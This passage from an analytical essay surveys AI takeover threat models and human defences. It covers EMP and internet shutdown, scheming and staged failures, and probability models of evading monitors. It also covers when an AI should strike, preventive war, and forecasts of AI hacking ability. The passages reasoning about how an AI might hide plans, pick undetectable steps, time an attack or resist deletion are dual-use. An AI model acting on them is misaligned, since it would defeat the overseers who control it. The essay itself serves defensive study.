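The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which may be enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. One warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150.

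The pulse would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. Vermeer doubts that it would, because the pulse might destroy the power grid while leaving well-shielded computers intact, and an AI with backups could then recover faster than its opponents. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

In theory, shutting down the internet would stop the AI's copies from spreading and working together. One method is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the central servers for this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another is to disconnect the more than 1,000 buildings where networks exchange traffic, and the undersea cables, of which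 more than 600 are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. A capable AI might still find other routes.

Shutting down the internet would immediately harm people, who rely on it to run banks, traffic systems and emergency services. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would then have to find and delete every copy, and organise this work without the internet.

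The third option is to release other programs against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed, while "hunter/killer" programs would look for the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers both speculative and warns that humans could lose control of them as well.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis. This supports Ahrenbach's view that early moves are worth much more than late ones. It also qualifies Karnofsky's concession about shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers, since this would work much better before an AI had spread. Governments could prepare by making parts of the internet quick to disconnect. However, an AI that got control of the disconnection system could use it to stop humans from communicating.

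Humans might survive even if all these measures fail. In another study, Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they found this possible but extremely difficult. They thought an AI was unlikely to do it through nuclear war or climate change, and that pandemics were a bigger threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer writes in an article about the study, Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that pandemics and nuclear war concern him more than "AI doom".

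Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control would have no need to hurry. This is a good reason not to count on extinction being difficult to cause. RAND's finding is still useful while people remain in control, because it suggests that an AI couldn't eliminate them in a single attack and that laboratories deserve particularly close protection.

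### Would defences improve as fast as attacks?

Humans would probably have better technology by the time of a takeover attempt than they have now. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that forecasts of takeover tend to overlook this. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the version that ends badly, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. In the same scenario, scientists cure cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin asks why nobody in such a world has built good defences against disease.

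Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant tests for infection by a factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most infectious diseases known, typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. These measures would reduce that to about one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. Sensors that look for unfamiliar genetic sequences could also detect a weapon designed to spread quietly. The numbers are rough guesses, and an AI could design something more infectious than measles. But Buterin's argument doesn't depend on perfect defences, because an AI that already has a strong position may not risk an attack that has a high chance of partly failing.

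He is also optimistic about computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman program for finding flaws would have a large advantage, but if software companies had such programs too, they could remove the flaws before release. He supports this with a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. This is weak evidence, since an attacker may need only one bug. He suggests that people resist manipulation by using their own AIs, which would be slightly less capable than the manipulator but loyal to their users.

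Buterin says all this can work only if Consensus-1 does not control everyone's local security forces, cannot disable all their defences at once by hacking, and does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, answers that in his scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The most capable AIs are all misaligned, and they would design the air filters and sensors. A commenter, Abram Demski, adds that these AIs could fail to produce any defence that stood in their way, or produce a poor version.

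Tom Davidson replies that humans might catch AIs that hold back ideas for defences. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that the evidence would be so clear. He compares the AI to OpenAI, which outsiders could criticise for failing to adopt reforms that would limit its power. People can't agree on whether this failure is sinister or merely a difference of opinion, so nothing happens. Lukas Finnveden thinks that the comparison depends on who is complaining, because OpenAI would respond if the government and most of the public demanded the same reforms. Kokotajlo accepts that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI,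 but he expects the company's leaders to trust it.

Davidson's test would expose missing ideas more easily than bad work. An AI could propose every defence on the experts' list and still put a subtle flaw in one of them. The test also can't reveal that the AI has left out a defence if the experts haven't thought of it themselves.

Buterin's argument is stronger if a trustworthy AI exists that is nearly as capable as the dangerous one. Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lead would be too much to overcome, while Davidson thinks that six months matters little when building physical infrastructure takes years. Finnveden expects that rival AIs could agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains if all of them were misaligned, so having several wouldn't be enough. Another reader suggests that one of them might get a better deal by siding with humans, but Ruthenis objects that humans couldn't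 make it keep its promise.

Humans can avoid part of this dispute by building defenses now. Ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps don't need a superhuman designer, and no present AI could secretly sabotage every ventilation system. Kokotajlo agrees that defenders will have more room if dangerous AI takes longer to arrive. But few people seem to be in a hurry. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he hasn't read Buterin's essay, asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared.

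### Humans with tools that don't plan ahead

Less ambitious tools than a loyal superintelligence might be enough. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish AIs with short-term goals from AIs with long-term ones. An AI with a short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as making a company as valuable as possible over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until they have tried it. They accept that someone might build a capable AI with long-term goals, but argue that it wouldn't have a large advantage over humans equipped with short-term AIs. They compare this contest to a company run entirely by AI competing with one whose human chief executive employs AI engineers.

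Their main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but it is hardly better for a day several months away. If business and politics work the same way, extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They support this with tests that the Swedish army gave its recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above.

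They also think that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error, because successes quickly become rare as plans get longer. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a 50-step plan succeeds about once in 200 attempts. An AI also can't restart the real world after each failure, as it can a game of chess.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range. They compare people with one another, and companies choose their leaders for many qualities that the army didn't test. A takeover also might not require long-range prediction. An AI with an ordinary strategy could react to events as they happen and win by carrying out each step better than its opponents. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AIs to surpass humans at hacking and marketing, two skills that a takeover would use. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and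 AIs have since learned to work alone for much longer. Buterin noted in July 2025 that the length of the tasks AIs could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Those tasks were still far shorter than a plan lasting years.

In comments on the essay, one reader argues that the AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. Another denies that engineers and scientists pursue only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined how someone might prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter. If science also depends on long-range planning, an AI that is excellent at science may have learned to plan.

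Barak and Edelman mention some evidence against their own view in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, presumably because the humans no longer had anything to add. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so human judgement may stay useful for longer elsewhere.

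Barak and Edelman's proposal partly answers Kokotajlo. An AI whose only goal is to check programs for security flaws has no reason to let flaws through to help a future takeover. People can also often check a solution that they couldn't have found. Barak and Edelman think that humans with such tools could prove mathematically that much more of their important software is secure, which would also protect it from human criminals. They admit that training on short tasks might accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, but they expect this to be easier to prevent than misalignment in an AI built to plan ahead.

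### Keeping plans from the AI

Ahrenbach assumes that the AI will know about human defences, which is reasonable for any that are described on the public internet. Language models learn from text that includes research papers and forum posts about how to control them. A company could remove these from the training text, but a model that can search the web could read them later.

The security team's plans may be no safer if they are kept private. Companies already let AI assistants read emails and documents, and an AI that could read the team's messages would know its specific plans and dates in advance. In the earlier example with two escape routes, an AI that had read the guards' schedule would take the unwatched route, and the team would never stop it. If both routes ran through one cable, a guard there would be just as effective whether or not the AI had read the schedule.

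Much of a defence can therefore be public. Cryptographers keep only the key secret and assume that attackers know how the code works, and Ahrenbach says the same about his chip locks. A company needs to hide only details such as where its next inspection will be, which tasks are tests, and when it plans to cut the power. Staff could settle these details in person or on computers that no AI can reach, and roll dice for random numbers.

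Large operations are much harder to hide. Vermeer estimates that physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and an AI that could read even a few of those people's messages might learn the date of the operation. Keeping a plan secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it, and means it can't deter anyone as a threat.

Publishing a forecast can sometimes help. Ahrenbach writes that an AI might want to arrange accidents for the people who had worked hardest to stop it. He hopes that saying this publicly has made such accidents look suspicious, so an AI trying to hide its intentions would avoid them. This can work only for moves that leave visible evidence, and only if people remember and believe the forecast.

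### Slowing AI projects down or sabotaging them

All these preparations take time, which is the main argument for slowing AI development. Buterin thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and notes that the technology that secures hardware would also help inspectors check that countries were complying. He worries that armed forces will demand exemptions, since he considers people close to the military the main source of danger.

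Kokotajlo also wants countries to jointly govern the development of advanced AI. In the same discussion, Noah Weinberger doubts that the United Nations could enforce a treaty, because the two leading competitors in AI, the United States and China, each have a veto in the Security Council. A pause could also leave humans worse off if one country or company ignored it. A reader of Ruthenis's essay imagines a case in which everyone else obeys, the one remaining project loses control of its AI, and nobody has an AI strong enough to fight it. This risk is greatest if Buterin is right that humans would need the world's second most capable AI to defend them.

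States could also slow each other down without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which saw a rival close to dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project. The state might begin with covert cyberattacks on training and go as far as bombing data centres. They think the expectation of sabotage would deter states from racing ahead, and call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

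A treaty and a campaign of sabotage both interfere with human developers before there is a dangerous AI to respond. For either, it is enough to know that a project is training a very capable system, without predicting the AI's moves. One country can carry out sabotage alone, which is an advantage over a treaty. But the attackers would need to know where the rival's project was and how far it had got, and they could easily damage a careful project while missing a reckless one. The victim might also treat the attack as an act of war. Treaty inspectors would have a better view of what each country was building. A state that expected sabotage would have a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make computing power harder for other countries to monitor.

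## What if the AI needs to succeed only once?

No defence that humans could prepare early would be certain to stop every takeover attempt. Humans have to stop every attempt because they can't undo a successful one, and another may follow each failure. The AI faces a similar problem within each attempt, because one mistake may expose it.

### Two calculations

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that humans recover from every failed attempt before they face the next. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

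1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the AI makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. Humans who stop 98 percent of attempts would therefore probably lose. To keep the AI's overall chance of success below 1 percent over 50 attempts, they could let through no more than about one attempt in 5,000.

The formula assumes that *p* never changes, but humans may learn from each failure. If each failure let them cut the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, the AI's chance of ever succeeding would never exceed about 18 percent, no matter how many times it tried. The AI might learn too. It can't if humans delete it after its first failure, but other copies of it may still be running, and a later model could read about what went wrong.

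The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a company's security has a flaw that any attempt would exploit, and no attempt can succeed without that flaw. Fifty attempts together then have the same 2 percent chance of success as a single attempt. Repetition helps the AI only if it can try something new or if luck plays a part each time.

Within a single attempt, the AI has to get every step past the humans. If a plan has *m* steps, and humans detect each one with probability *d*, the whole plan stays hidden with probability

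(1 − d)ᵐ

A 20-step plan with a 5 percent chance of detection at each step stays hidden about 36 percent of the time. If humans act on only half of their detections, because they doubt the evidence or don't want to lose the AI's work, they fail to stop the plan about 60 percent of the time.

This formula also assumes that the chances of missing each step are independent, but here a link between them would help the AI. If people who miss the first step would miss all the others for the same reason, the plan stays hidden 95 percent of the time. A capable AI would look for steps that people would miss for the same reason. It would also prefer short plans, since a five-step plan stays hidden 77 percent of the time even if the chances are independent.

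Knowing the plan in advance can raise *d*. A person who had never heard the forecast would see little significance in someone being hired for an innocent-looking task, as happens in the sequence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If knowing the strategy raised the chance of noticing each of the 20 steps from 5 to 10 percent, the plan would stay hidden only 12 percent of the time.

The two calculations can be combined, because an attempt succeeds only if all its steps do. If humans catch and stop each of 20 steps 18 percent of the time, a plan succeeds about 2 percent of the time, and fifty such plans give the AI the 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If humans catch and stop each step 40 percent of the time, that chance falls below 0.2 percent. Moderately good monitoring could therefore defeat even a persistent AI, if a takeover requires many separate steps.

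### The first critical try

Humans may also have only one chance to find out whether their methods for making AIs safe work on a very powerful system. Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), calls this the "first critical try". He argues that if the methods fail on an AI able to kill everyone, nobody will be left to improve them. He doesn't claim that the problem would defeat researchers with a hundred years and unlimited tries.

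In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when no AI or group of AIs could kill everyone, and After, when at least one could. Researchers can survive failed experiments only Before, but they need their results to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it already had the chance to take over, and watch what it did. But to know whether the test had worked, and whether a smarter successor would behave the same way, they would need a theory of AI minds that they had never been able to check After.

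Critics reply that AIs will gain power gradually. Bob would run a real town, then a province, then the country. If he planned to betray everyone, he would have to hide it perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes in the rest of his work. The critics expect many increasingly serious failures before any that could be fatal. They may be right, but fixing those failures would show only that the fixes worked on an AI that couldn't yet win.

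In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that being able to correct some mistakes doesn't protect a project from the ones it can't correct. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive new software on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA also lost its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked through a valve and built up over eleven months of weightlessness, conditions that tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce.

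His third example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built after the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, long enough for France to send troops. In 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes and France fell. The French could lose a skirmish without losing the war, and their generals had tried many things, but France got no second chance at the war as a whole.

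Some developers nevertheless plan to rely on correcting mistakes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes making it a top priority to build and test safeguards that would let developers change course if a model turned out to be misaligned. Viking 1 shows how such a plan can fail, since the error in its battery update disabled the means of correcting it. A misaligned AI would have a reason to disable its developers' means of correction on purpose.

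In the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability*, readers quote some of the people Yudkowsky may have had in mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had accused him of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that experiments before it can't teach anything. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that experiments do teach something, and that the question is whether they teach enough. Other readers reply that the disagreement is then about how much experiments teach, which historical analogies can't settle. That seems right, because space probes show that tests can fail to carry over to real conditions, but they don't show how often this will happen with tests of AIs.

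Another reader describes all three disasters as cases where things went off course faster than the people in charge could correct them. The Viking engineers lost all ability to make corrections, the Mars Observer team never saw the problem coming, and the French misjudged both how fast things would go wrong and how fast they could respond. Foreknowledge could help, because people who know roughly how an AI would go wrong can watch for early signs and prepare their response.

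Another comment points out that both sides of a war get only one try, and that Germany's plan worked. A takeover would also be the AI's first critical try. It couldn't rehearse against real armies and governments without revealing itself, and its developers might delete it if it failed. It would have to generalise from simulations and small deceptions, much as humans would have to generalise from weak AIs.

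### Does there have to be a critical try?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what a "first critical try" is and whether it can be avoided. In one sense, anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they couldn't learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that they don't worry. Humans also landed on the Moon on their first attempt, after practising in similar situations where mistakes were less serious. Carlsmith therefore thinks much of the worry about AI depends on a separate claim, that humans can't learn enough from safer practice.

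He ties the critical try to when an AI first has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. Until then, humans are safe because the AI can't win, but afterwards their safety depends on it choosing not to try. They might not notice when this happens, and each more powerful AI could put them in the same position again.

A single AI might have such an advantage, but Carlsmith thinks humans should try to prevent this, and perhaps could, by keeping power widely distributed and improving their defences. However, those defences might consist of other AIs. If only AI guards can restrain the AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, it and its guards may be able to take over together. Humans could reduce the danger by using tools that don't pursue goals, or by making sure the AIs can't communicate unmonitored. Carlsmith still thinks it likely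 that some group of AIs will eventually be able to win by cooperating, if development continues unabated. Yudkowsky adds that humans would get only one try at any scheme for using superintelligent AIs to restrain one another.

AIs could also disempower humanity without cooperating. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping and copying itself across servers in one country, and a second doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. Humans may have regained control after the first escape if the second comes six months later, but may not have if it comes only days later. Even AIs that never communicate might choose the same moment, for example during a war or after a natural disaster, when all of them have a better chance of succeeding. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to act before humans tighten security, or in the hope of sharing the gains.

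The assumption that humans recover between attempts fails when many attempts arrive together. Investigators would have time to learn from each of fifty attempts spread over fifty years, but if all fifty came in a week, the same investigators would have to divide their time among them, and some attempts that would have failed alone might succeed.

### Would failed takeovers come first?

The blogger titotal, who played chess against Stockfish, expects failed takeovers that humans can learn from, because the most reckless AI will act first. In one of titotal's simulations, a thousand AIs secretly plan takeovers that need ten years of preparation. Their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, when it is far from ready. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes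 after about 7.5 years, and with three there is a reasonable chance that the first attacker is ready.

The result changes if AIs improve quickly enough. In another version, new AIs appear over 50 years, while the preparation time needed falls from 100 years to one. The early AIs are overconfident, but they still expect to need so long that a later, more accurate AI finishes first. When titotal reduced the initial 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

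These simulations treat each AI's error as independent. If every AI has a 1 percent chance of acting far too soon, the same formula as before gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent AIs will do so, but only a 3 percent chance that at least one of three will. Here the repeated chances help humans. However, a company may run millions of copies of one model, and those copies would probably all share the same misjudgement or all avoid it, so the number of independent AIs could be small even if many AIs are running.

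Kokotajlo doubts that a failed takeover will precede a successful one, even if AIs improve gradually. He treats taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work as separate abilities. If AIs become good at deception and judgement first, none will attempt a takeover until it is likely to succeed. In his analogy, sailors who plan a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain.

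The researcher debating Kokotajlo agreed that there might be no failed takeover, but expected smaller harms to come first. This researcher assumed that AIs would improve without sudden jumps, and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AIs could cause each kind of harm. Given those assumptions, the researcher estimated a 90 percent chance of something like an AI embezzling money, a 60 percent chance of something like an AI secretly blowing up a rival's building, and a 20 percent chance of a failed takeover. The numbers are guesses, but the order makes sense because an AI can profit from embezzlement without risking everything on one attempt. Kokotajlo thinks these lesser warnings would make people only somewhat more careful.

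Kokotajlo is right about takeovers only if almost every AI capable of a serious attempt judges its chances well, since a single one that judges them badly is enough for titotal to be right. Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistent errors in language models, which favours titotal because a system that behaves differently each time may act without sensibly judging the timing. Kokotajlo's case is stronger if the first AIs with a real chance of winning are a few carefully trained models.

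Humans could also draw the wrong lesson from a failed takeover attempt, because an AI might stage one. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, gives two examples. In the first, an AI attempts a takeover when a certain instruction is missing from its prompt and behaves well when the instruction is there. Its developers conclude that the instruction prevents takeovers and rely on it for more powerful models. In the second, an AI that has already copied itself onto outside servers lets humans catch a crude attempt, so that they will pause rival AI projects while it prepares the real one. Lermen is sceptical in general about learning from the behaviour of very smart AIs because, unlike a falling apple, an AI could predict what people will conclude from an experiment.

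Staging a failure would make little sense for most misaligned AIs, because it would reveal the intentions they were trying to hide and might lead to a permanent ban instead of a convenient pause. It would suit an AI with other copies already out of humans' reach, but those copies would be a bigger problem than the misleading experiment. Lermen's first example is the more useful of the two. It shows why developers shouldn't trust a safeguard merely because attempts stopped when they added it. Before relying on the safeguard, they could have a separate team try to get a model past it.

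### Acting now or waiting

An AI that intends to take over has to choose when to try. In the simplest case it gets one attempt and cares only about whether it succeeds. It should then act now if

chance now > chance later × probability of surviving until then

Suppose an attempt today would have a 20 percent chance of success and an attempt in two years would have a 60 percent chance, but the AI has a 30 percent chance of lasting two years. Waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent, chance of success, so it acts now. If its chance of lasting were 50 percent, waiting would give it a 30 percent chance of success, and it would wait.

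"Surviving" here includes keeping the goals that made the AI want to take over. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI would gain by behaving well in training so that it could seek power later. It might not gain if training kept changing its goals despite its good behaviour, or if it never got enough power to make up for what it gave up while waiting. Carlsmith estimated about a 25 percent chance that ordinary training of a capable AI that has goals and understands its situation would produce one that behaves well largely for this reason. If an AI had an 80 percent chance of avoiding discovery, a 50 percent chance of keeping its goals and a 75 percent chance of not losing its position to a stronger rival, and the three were independent, it would have a 30 percent chance of surviving in this sense.

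Foreknowledge reduces the AI's chance of surviving while it waits. People who expect a treacherous turn will search for hidden goals, retrain models they suspect, and replace them sooner. If these measures cut that chance from 50 to 30 percent, an AI that would otherwise have waited would act immediately.

| What the AI does | Takeover | Failed attempt | Humans remove it before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
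| Waits, with a 50% chance of surviving | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Acts now | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Waits, with a 30% chance of surviving | 18% | 12% | 70% |

The provoked attempt is weaker, and the chance of a takeover falls from 30 to 20 percent. In this simple model, shortening the AI's life can never improve its chances, because it was already choosing the better of its two options. But humans now face a certain attack, which could kill many people even if it fails, whereas before they would have removed the AI quietly half the time.

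Humans would do better still if the AI waited with only a 30 percent chance of surviving. They could get it to wait by keeping their new measures secret, so that it still believed its chance was 50 percent. They could also strengthen their present defences before announcing the new ones. If an immediate attempt had only a 10 percent chance of success, the AI would prefer the 18 percent chance it would get by waiting, even if it knew all about the search for hidden goals. A company should therefore secure its servers and power switches before it threatens to find and delete misaligned models.

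### Bargaining and preventive war

Political scientists have long studied why two sides fight when both could do better by making a deal. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies their work to AIs that have goals that conflict with ours and are roughly as powerful as humans. It leaves out much stronger AIs because they would lose very little by fighting us.

He starts from the bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. A war destroys a share *c* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI would win with probability *w*, it expects to get w(1 − c) from fighting, and the humans expect (1 − w)(1 − c). When the sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting.

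A deal may be impossible if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and the humans put theirs at 80 percent. The AI won't accept less than 0.56 of the pot and the humans won't accept less than 0.64, which add up to more than the whole pot. Goldstein expects such disagreements partly because AI abilities are hard to measure and no AI has fought this kind of war before.

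Even if the sides agree about the odds, a shift in power can make peace impossible. Suppose the pot is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period destroys a fifth of it in both periods and gives the rest to the winner. Humans would win 80 percent of the time now, but only 30 percent of the time in the second period, after the AI has improved. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the entire pot in the first period, and in the second it only has to give them what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.24 to humans, so they do better by attacking, even if the AI offers them everything it has now. Both sides would gain if the AI could commit to sharing more later, but humans have no reason to believe its promise.

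Scholars call this a *preventive war*. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and some scholars' view that the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia from growing stronger. He adds that the rising side may expect the attack and strike first. The AI's choice then follows the timing rule, because a planned human attack lowers its chance of surviving until it is strong. People who forecast a takeover could help start the conflict they feared, as each side reacts to what it expects from the other.

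Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most writers on AI risk have worried that an AI would cause a catastrophe while carrying out its assigned objective, and have overlooked the possibility that it would attack humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. A public plan to delete powerful AIs on weak evidence would give an AI reason to see humans that way.

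Goldstein reports Fearon's view that rational opponents can often adjust to gradual shifts in power by bargaining, which makes sudden jumps more dangerous. He therefore suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow and restricting the use of AIs to improve other AIs. Some compromises would themselves shift power and so change what each side can demand next. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself.

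A war of this kind might also be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare cities and avoid poison gas because each side can retaliate in kind. AIs may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Without such limits, the first open conflict could settle the outcome, and humans would not get the series of survivable attempts that the 64 percent calculation assumes.

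Governments could fall into the same trap with one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to build superintelligence could make a country fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both countries might expect to win a war. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Carlsmith suggests that several AIs might seek power at once during some kinds of upheaval, and a war between major powers would be one of them.

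Goldstein would also make peace more attractive to AIs by giving them property, enforceable contracts and a place in democratic institutions. If the AI in the timing example valued a secure, peaceful future a quarter as much as a successful takeover, it would prefer peace to a 20 percent chance of winning now or an 18 percent chance of surviving to win later. But a deal that protected the AI would also let it survive until its chance of winning was 60 percent, when it would gain by breaking the deal. Humans would have to keep that later chance below 25 percent for the deal to last.

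## What if humans underestimate the AI?

To keep an AI's chance of winning low, humans need to know roughly how strong it is, and they can't learn that from a forecast of its strategy. Suppose the security team from the earlier example is guarding the network cable that both escape routes use. The team has chosen the right place to guard, but it believes the AI will get past a guard 20 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. Because one guard seems nearly sufficient, the team also sees little reason to buy the better monitoring tools it needs.

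Humans who underestimate how fast AIs improve may guard the right thing too late. Suppose AIs can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and a company wants its defences ready before they can complete 16-hour tasks. The task length must double four times, which would take 32 months if it doubles every 8 months, but less than 19 if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the faster rate is right, a company that planned for the slower one would finish more than a year late. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated both rates for hacking tasks, three months apart.

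Overestimating the AI also does harm. A company can waste money guarding against a harmless model and lose the work it could have done. A government that wrongly expects an AI to become unbeatable may attack first, as in the preventive wars that Goldstein describes.

### How well have people forecast AI abilities?

AISI's two rates describe a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

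In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether this is a faster trend or a single jump. Its tests limit how much text a model can process on each task, so they understate what the models could do with more. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one of which no model had finished before. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how it would do against a security team.

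AISI was extrapolating from its own measurements, but experts who relied more on judgement have also guessed too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one version of the test.

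A reader of the survey points out that this version had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The experts guessed too low, but the apparent five-year error comes from only a few problems. The institute had also found underestimates on three older benchmarks, so bad luck is a less likely explanation.

In a larger survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and they made errors in both directions. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

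| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
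| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters' largest error on a benchmark was to underestimate AI's hacking ability, which is also the skill in the table that an escaping AI would most need. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny.

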